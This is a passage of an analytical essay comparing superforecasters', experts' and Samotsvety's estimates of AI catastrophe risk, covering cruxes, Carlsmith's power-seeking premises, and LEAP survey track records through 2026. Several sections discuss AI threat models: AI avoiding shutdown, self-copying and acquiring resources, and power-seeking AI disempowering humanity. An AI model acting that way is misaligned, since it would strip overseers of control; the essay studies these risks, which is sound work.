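In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. A central argument on the concerned side was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics understood this argument and accepted that it was possible, but they objected that nobody had shown it happening in practice, and that deception and violence are often inefficient ways for an AI to achieve its goals.

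Rosenberg and colleagues describe the project as "moderate" evidence in their summary, and "strong" evidence in their conclusion, that a lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and people can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why the opponent finds them convincing. But the sceptics had heard the case for concern, so their low estimates can't be due merely to unfamiliarity with it.

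### Events that could narrow the gap by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are events whose outcome would change their estimates of the risk. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen as well as important if it does. The organisers measured this with the value of information. If *p* is someone's current estimate of the risk, *c* is the chance that the crux event happens, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are their estimates if it does or doesn't, the value is

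*c* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is how much the person expects their log score on the main question to improve once they know what happened. The organisers then divided this expected improvement by the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks a crux event has a 20% chance of happening. They would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would be about 5% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For the median concerned expert, the best of the cruxes resolving by 2030 was about this informative. For the median sceptic the figure was nearly 10%, but sceptics had much less uncertainty to resolve.

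The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers illustrated its effect with a sceptic they called Blake and a concerned expert they called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
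| Current estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging Blake's and Yael's log-odds gives a 22% chance that the testers find these abilities. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, only one point less than now. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. The gap would shrink if the testers found nothing, because Yael would become less worried, but it would grow if they found the abilities.

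No single question could be expected to change the sceptics' estimates much more. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise that estimate to 1% or higher. The median sceptic said that a positive finding from METR would raise their estimate to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

Progress in AI's abilities often affected the participants' risk estimates less than one might expect. One crux was whether AI would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned expert 10%. But the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, so a solution would barely change their estimate.

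For both sides, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would by then give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. The concerned experts' question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned expert would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

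Each side was therefore willing to defer, but mostly to its own authorities. After weeks of discussion, the participants still disagreed about whose opinion counted as evidence. This is a problem for a reader who hopes well-informed forecasters will agree on whom to trust.

These answers are also rough. Few people have practised forecasting how a future event would change their beliefs, and nobody scores them on it. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned expert said that two AI disasters of increasing severity by 2030 would raise their estimate to 37%. When the organisers asked them to spend about an hour on nearly the same question, the answer was 17%, lower than their original estimate.

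### Finding more informative questions

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and put them to eight superforecasters.

The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The best interview question, which resolves after 2030, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response. It was worth 6.3% of perfect knowledge to the superforecasters, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

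This is a further reason to discount records from forecasting platforms, since people build them mostly on questions that the superforecasters themselves found uninformative about extinction. But the study was small, and its participants were all either worried experts or fairly sceptical superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the two groups valued different questions because of their forecasting skill, their training or their existing views about the risk.

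### Different timescales and burdens of proof

Both sides in the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned expert gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, with three of the 11 answering "never", while the concerned experts' median answer was 2045.

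In follow-up interviews, sceptics explained why they expected this delay of centuries. They thought that the last few percent of tasks might need humans for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robotics would progress more slowly than AI's ability to think. Some also thought that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or that AI and humans would gradually merge.

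The two groups' forecasts were closer when they covered a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these in the next thousand years, and the median concerned expert gave 40%. Before 2100 the figures were 7.6% and 35%, so the sceptics mostly expected any such harm to come later. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was alarmingly high.

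Rosenberg and colleagues also traced part of the disagreement to the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was that humanity would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned experts thought it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves, since humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived.

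Each starting point leads to a different calculation. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A worried expert lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. Neither list looks unreasonable, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which one is right.

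We can't use good scores on short-run questions to decide which forecasters to defer to about AI risk either. The average question in a large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters was open for 214 days. Someone who thinks the world always changes slowly and someone who thinks it changes slowly until AI surpasses humans would answer most such questions the same way and earn the same score.

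Even waiting until 2030 may not help much, because when an unlikely event doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence in favor of the forecasters who gave it a lower probability. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever side turns out to be right about AI in 2030.

The sides may also disagree about what a change would mean once it happened. The median concerned expert gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower their estimate, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that humans had learned to control it.

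### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's argument

Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, ran the other test. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay it $231,000 to have superforecasters review a report by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation, on the risk of power-seeking AI. Carlsmith splits the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, the result was roughly 5%, and Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% a year later.

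In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, each reviewed the report alone. They then discussed it as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could update their forecasts a final time in May 2023. The table gives the median forecasts. APS systems are the capable, planning, strategically aware AI systems in Samotsvety's question.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Alone, Sep 2022 | Team, May 2023 |
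|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
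| Existential catastrophe by 2070 | 0.3% | 1% |

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares the team's final answers with the original report. Carlsmith gave the last three premises 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 25%, while the superforecasters' medians for the same premises multiply to 0.5%. But their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, about twice the 20% implied by Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5%. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous AI would be possible and tempting to build, and far more confident that humans would stop it from taking over.

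Among the 18 reviewers who worked alone and gave a single number for the overall risk, estimates ran from zero to 15%. The median was 0.15% for the ten AI experts and 0.35% for the eight others, so knowing about AI didn't make a typical superforecaster more worried. The experts gave both the highest and the lowest estimates. The two groups differed most on the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, where the experts' median was 20% and the others' was about 95%. On the fourth premise, that AI would seek power in ways that did great damage, the experts' median was 13.5% and the others' was 40%.

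Some reviewers' overall estimates didn't match their answers on the premises. The expert who gave 15% overall had assigned the premises probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. Perhaps this person was thinking of paths to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's six steps, but the mismatch is still a reason not to read too much into any single number.

The rise from 0.3% to 1% doesn't show that studying the arguments made superforecasters more worried. The product of their median answers to the premises fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, which suggests the opposite. New people had also joined, and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime. If discussion did raise the estimate, the effect was much too small to bring it near Samotsvety's.

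### Why similar reading left skilled people far apart

Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or skimmed the same report and discussed it together, yet they put the probability of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. The superforecasters' answers imply a probability of roughly 0.5% to 2.5% that AI would disempower humanity by 2070. The low figure comes from multiplying their first five medians, and the high one from dividing their overall 1% by 40%. The later deadline in Samotsvety's question could explain part of the difference, but hardly a factor of ten.

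Both groups also estimated the risk if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, which allows a closer comparison. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and its members less involved in effective altruism gave 23%. The superforecasters' question included outcomes in which people survive, so a narrow focus on extinction can't be the main reason for the gap.

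Eli Lifland of Samotsvety drew almost the opposite lesson from Carlsmith's report. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objects that the report's structure may push both Carlsmith and readers towards estimates that are too low. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The disagreement about the burden of proof recurs here between people who had studied the same report.

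The selection of participants explains some of the results. The adversarial collaboration admitted only sceptics whose forecasts were below 1% at the end of the XPT, so it excluded any superforecaster whom the tournament had already persuaded. This made it less likely to find that exposure to the arguments changes minds. Good Judgment didn't sort its reviewers into camps beforehand, so they are better evidence. Their median forecast was also low.

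A similar selection effect makes the worry of long-term specialists less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk and it convinces 100 of them. If half of the convinced people go on to study the subject for years, but only 2% of the others do, there will be 68 specialists, and 50 of them (74%) will be worried, even though the case convinced only 10% of the people who heard it. The share of specialists who are worried is therefore poor evidence of whether the case is strong or weak.

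Group discussion may have brought estimates closer together within Samotsvety and within Good Judgment's team. Discussion can't be the whole explanation, because Samotsvety's individual estimates still ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Discussion between the two sides did even less to produce agreement.

Prior beliefs probably matter more. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned expert's odds of catastrophe were about 200 times the median sceptic's. Suppose both then saw evidence that multiplied their odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptic would go from 0.12% to 1.2% and the expert from 20% to 71%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

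Time spent on the arguments therefore can't settle whether to defer to the superforecasters or Samotsvety. If it were the deciding factor, we would trust Carlsmith more than either group, since he wrote the argument that both read. Lifland himself ranks Carlsmith in the top category. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% by 2070 is well above the superforecasters' 1%, but could easily be below what Samotsvety would have said for the same event and date. After reading the superforecasters' reviews, Carlsmith moved only somewhat in their direction.

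## Scores on questions about AI progress, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe, but superforecasters, AI experts and people who expect rapid progress have all made dated forecasts about AI, and many of these have now resolved. These forecasts are much closer in subject to AI risk than forecasts about elections or oil prices.

The largest collection comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report recruiting 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys go out about once a month, and experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each. In the 2022 tournament,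 superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on standard tests by more than experts did, so LEAP also shows whether superforecasters learned from that mistake.

### What the panel expected

The table compares median forecasts with results. The revenue figures and the latest FrontierMath score come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd is also on the panel.

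| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) score in 2026 | 14% | – | – | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
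| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | Similar | Similar | Yes, September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might need several days to solve. 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, but AI passed 90% about four years before then. Across LEAP's first three surveys as a whole, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did.

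The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a top score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. When the institute asked the question, the best models had solved one problem each, and three in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The top score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, although the number of problems that at least one AI system could solve rose only from three to five. Superforecasters also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

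A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours are how long a human expert would need, not how long the AI works. LEAP's question used the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year.

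The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' forecasts of whether another would be solved with AI. Their median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the 58 superforecasters gave similar answers. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI.

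A forecast of 10% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. But experts and superforecasters did about equally badly, so the result gives no reason to prefer either group. It is more useful for comparing individuals, because it favours the tenth of experts who gave at least 44.5% over the median expert by more than 4 to 1.

Some of the low forecasts may have had little to do with AI. Panelists pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which would rule out 2027 however good the proof was. Others doubted the technology, including one mathematician who wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative work of this kind.

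People outside LEAP also failed to predict this result. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, where methods that work in other fields seem to fail, though some experts don't think there is a problem.

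### Whether forecasters were really too slow

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If only accuracy about AI progress mattered, readers should perhaps defer to these leaders, but they have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress.

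However, judging forecasts before their deadlines makes them look too slow. A forecast that AI will score 75% by 2030 can be proven too low in 2026, but it can't be proven too high until 2030 is over. Similarly, in October 2026, forecasts of revenue and time horizons for the end of the year could already have been proven too low, but not too high.

Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are a fairer test, and they look more accurate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It was 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld,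 which tests simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking.

The FrontierMath forecast was impressive, because the best score was 2% when the survey opened and rose to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 22 forecasters gave a similar estimate of 42.4%. LEAP's panelists would have forecast well by copying these numbers. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The typical panelist therefore expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than the earlier survey's typical respondent expected by the end of 2025.

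Todd's own results suggest that "underestimated" can be a little harsh. Todd counts five formal forecasts. In three, the result fell within the stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. LEAP asks forecasters for their 25th and 75th percentiles, and only half of the results should fall between those if a forecaster is well calibrated. If Todd means these ranges, three out of five is about what we should expect.

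A sensible forecast can also turn out too low because the forecaster was unsure which trend would continue. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd often chose numbers halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to grow fourfold or tenfold in a year, and a forecaster predicts the geometric mean, 6.3. If it grows tenfold, the forecast is 37% too low, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Todd admits to one error, treating a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural successor to a rise from 2% to 4%. The earlier rise was a doubling, so on a steady exponential trend the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%.

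Some superforecasters use exponential trends. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one predicts the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars by doubling it about once a year, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030. The experts' medians for the same years were 7.3% and 20%. The superforecaster was cautious partly because an accident could lead to tighter regulation and a year without growth.

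General forecasting skill doesn't seem to have helped people predict the pace of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues had scores for 832 volunteers from the public on 24 earlier questions, such as the national temperature ranking for May 2025 and the closing price of Meta's shares. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable in half of the cases. The more accurate group expected less progress in 28% of cases and more progress in 22%. The range of skill among these volunteers may differ from that among superforecasters, but the result gives little support for deferring on AI progress to people who are good at other questions.

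### How superforecasters changed their minds

LEAP asked in its first survey, and again in its eighth, nine months later, how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the scale panelists used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

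| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved their forecasts nearly twice as far as experts did, and the gap between them fell by about half. By then superforecasters expected some developments sooner than experts did. Their median date for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defined as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, would arrive before 2100. If it arrives, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, though the definition and the participants differed.

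A change of this size counts against the superforecasters' old numbers, which started lower than the experts' and so needed more correction. It is also a reason to trust their current numbers more, since people who notice and fix an error are better guides than people who don't. We can roughly compare how strongly each group responded by assuming that AI will reach either level 7 or level 9. The group averages then imply that the superforecasters raised their probability of level 9 from 25% to 44.5%, while the experts raised theirs from 43% to 53%. The superforecasters therefore treated nine months of news as evidence favoring level 9 by 2.4 to 1, and the experts treated it as evidence favoring level 9 by 1.5 to 1.

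That could mean that superforecasters learn better from evidence, that they had followed AI less closely and had more to learn, or that they moved towards the experts' published answers. In the last case, a reader who treats the two groups' agreement as independent support would be counting the experts twice.

Repeated changes in one direction would be a worse sign. If we can predict that superforecasters will keep raising their estimates, we should use the number we expect them to reach now. For example, another rise of 0.39 would take them from 7.89 to 8.28. One revision isn't enough to establish such a pattern, but their misses in 2022 were in the same direction.

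Much of the movement by individuals was probably noise. Among the panelists who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much, although they had all lived through the same nine months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of the same people may help to separate real learning from noise. This is harder with separate surveys of AI researchers. Their median date for AGI moved from 2061 to 2047 in a few years, which might reflect new evidence or just an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The superforecasters' date of 2047, which is 21 years away, also fits that habit.

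### The record of people who expected fast progress

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety is one of the project's researchers, so its record is also some evidence about Samotsvety's side of the dispute. Todd cites the project's own assessment that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 27 to 34 months, arriving between the summer of 2027 and early 2028.

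*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, though. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion. The superforecasters' prediction of $90 billion for two companies looks closer, but the two forecasts covered different quantities and dates, so we can't tell from this who forecast revenue better.

The AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates later after publishing *AI 2027*, then sharply earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest dates gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding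 up research at one company.

Changes in both directions are less suspicious than a steady drift, because nobody could have predicted the next change. But at least one of the project's changes must have been in the wrong direction. If such AI arrives in 2027, the project was wrong to move its dates later, and if it arrives well after 2029, the project was wrong to move them earlier again. A reader should treat any of its dates as uncertain by several years.

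Other forecasters who took rapid progress seriously also had to revise their forecasts. Sentinel, a group co-founded by Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety to forecast global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher found their own January 2026 forecasts of AI's software skills much too conservative within weeks of making them. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 hadn't brought unusually fast progress. These forecasters often underestimated AI too, though their initial estimates were usually higher.

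Samotsvety's forecasts from 2022 look fairly good by this standard. The team gave a 32% chance of AGI by 2042. In 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, or roughly 25% by 2042. The definitions of AGI differ, but Samotsvety was already at least as confident of AGI by 2042 as the median expert was four years later.

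Forecasters who did well on AI's abilities did much worse on politics and culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later a main writer of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots that developed into agents and wrote notes to themselves as they reasoned, and he gave a good estimate of the computing power behind the largest training run of 2024. But he predicted a much bigger surge in AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, which never appeared. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the country's leading AI companies still compete with one another.

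### How far the results favour the fast side

Anyone who leans towards fast progress will look skilled after a few fast years. Suppose skilled forecasters correctly predict 80% of the time whether AI will progress faster than the consensus forecast over the next two years, and unskilled ones guess at random. If AI does progress faster, a skilled forecaster is only 1.6 times as likely as an unskilled one to have predicted it, however many tests the AI systems pass. A second correct prediction, about a separate period, would raise this ratio to about 2.6.

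Over a longer period, people who expected AI soon have had both successes and failures. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted AGI for the late 2020s. Their date now looks far better than Moravec's first one, but when enough people make predictions, some will pick a good date by luck.

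Better evidence of skill would come from people who expected fast change in some areas and slow change in others, and were right about both. Todd's record is modest evidence of this kind, because Todd expected large gains in AI's abilities but no large effect yet on GDP or employment. Most other forecasters were also right about the economy, so that prediction doesn't set Todd apart. Kokotajlo expected dramatic political changes that didn't come, which is evidence against this kind of skill.

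The questions also overlap heavily, as the XPT's questions about AI did, so the five subjects in LEAP's table are far from independent tests. Suppose a forecaster on the fast side gave each of the five results twice the probability that a superforecaster did. If the results were independent, they would favour that forecaster by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. With an average correlation of 0.7, they count as only about 1.3 independent results, and the ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1. If both sides started with equal weight, the fast side would then get 71% of the weight on questions about AI progress.

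Even that figure rests on the assumption that both sides gave probabilities, but people on the fast side often didn't. *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict in July 2025 how far AI would get in mathematics. But someone who makes a bold prediction without a probability gets full credit if it comes true and can call it one possibility among many if it doesn't. LEAP's forecasters gave numbers, so their errors are easier to see.

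In their latest forecasts, the AI Futures Project's forecasters give probabilities of 35% to 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Suppose superforecasters would give 3%, roughly in keeping with a median date in the 2040s. If the event happens, the result will favour the project's forecasters by a factor of 12 to 22. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. But the project's forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so a pause by governments or companies would prevent this comparison.

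## Whether skill at forecasting AI progress carries over to AI catastrophe

Forecasts of test scores and revenue are mostly about how capable AI will become. The risk of a catastrophe also depends on what happens once very capable AI exists. We can write it as

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe if no AGI).

A good record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to trust someone's probability of AGI, but less clearly a reason to trust their estimate of how dangerous AGI would be. It therefore matters whether skilled forecasters disagree about the probability of AGI or about its danger.

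### How much of the gap is about timelines

In a survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold on the assumption that it did, from a median of 0.225% to 1%. (The 0.225% comes from the same survey and is a little lower than the 0.38% they had given in the tournament itself.)

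We can use these numbers to calculate how much a faster timeline would change the superforecasters' extinction estimate. Multiplying the 13% chance of AGI by 2070 by the 1% chance of extinction if it arrives gives 0.13%. The remaining 0.095% must come from the other 87% of cases, which implies about a 0.11% chance of extinction if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. Medians don't have to combine this way, but if they do, a 50% chance of AGI would have made the extinction estimate 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.11%, or about 0.6%. Even certainty of AGI by 2070 would have raised it to only 1%.

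On the same assumption about AGI, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe, and its five members less involved in effective altruism gave 23%. Samotsvety's probability of AGI by 2070 was probably about 50%, based on a straight line between its 32% for 2042 and 73% for 2100. Samotsvety and the other group differed by a factor of about 4 on the probability of AGI, and by a factor of 38 on the probability of catastrophe under that assumption.

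The factor of 38 exaggerates the disagreement, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive. On a broader question that included such outcomes, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 6%, about a sixth of Samotsvety's figure. The ratios for timelines and danger multiply, so we can use their logarithms to divide up the total gap. Timelines account for 27% of it if the estimates of danger differ by a factor of 38, and 42% if they differ by a factor of 6. One superforecaster in the XPT guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become.

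Timelines may explain more of the disagreement about mass death. If the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe also rose by a factor of 4.4 on the assumption of AGI, it would reach about 9%. If half of Samotsvety's existential catastrophes killed a tenth of humanity, its comparable figure would be 19%, only twice as high. But the superforecasters' estimate would probably rise by less than a factor of 4.4, because weaker AI could cause mass death more easily than extinction. Correcting the timeline would therefore narrow the gap, but probably to no less than a factor of two.

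The answer also depends on what counts as very capable AI. The XPT's superforecasters expected "advanced AI" by 2060, but they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by then. When Hadshar's team put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs and spending into Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, the result was about a 35% chance of such growth by 2070. The model assumes that enough computing power would bring this about, which the superforecasters may have doubted. Still, many of them seem to have expected the inputs to AI to grow quickly without expecting the world to change much, and questions about test scores wouldn't measure that scepticism.

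### Estimates under slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, experts estimated the danger under different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' medians for both scenarios, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians without any assumption about progress. The table compares these with the XPT's figures for the same kind of event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

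| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high if AI progress is rapid. Similarly, the superforecasters' extinction estimate was 4.4 times as high if AGI arrived. A forecaster who was completely wrong about the speed of AI might therefore be wrong about the risk by a factor of about five, which is large but smaller than the nearly twelvefold gap between 2.13% and 25%.

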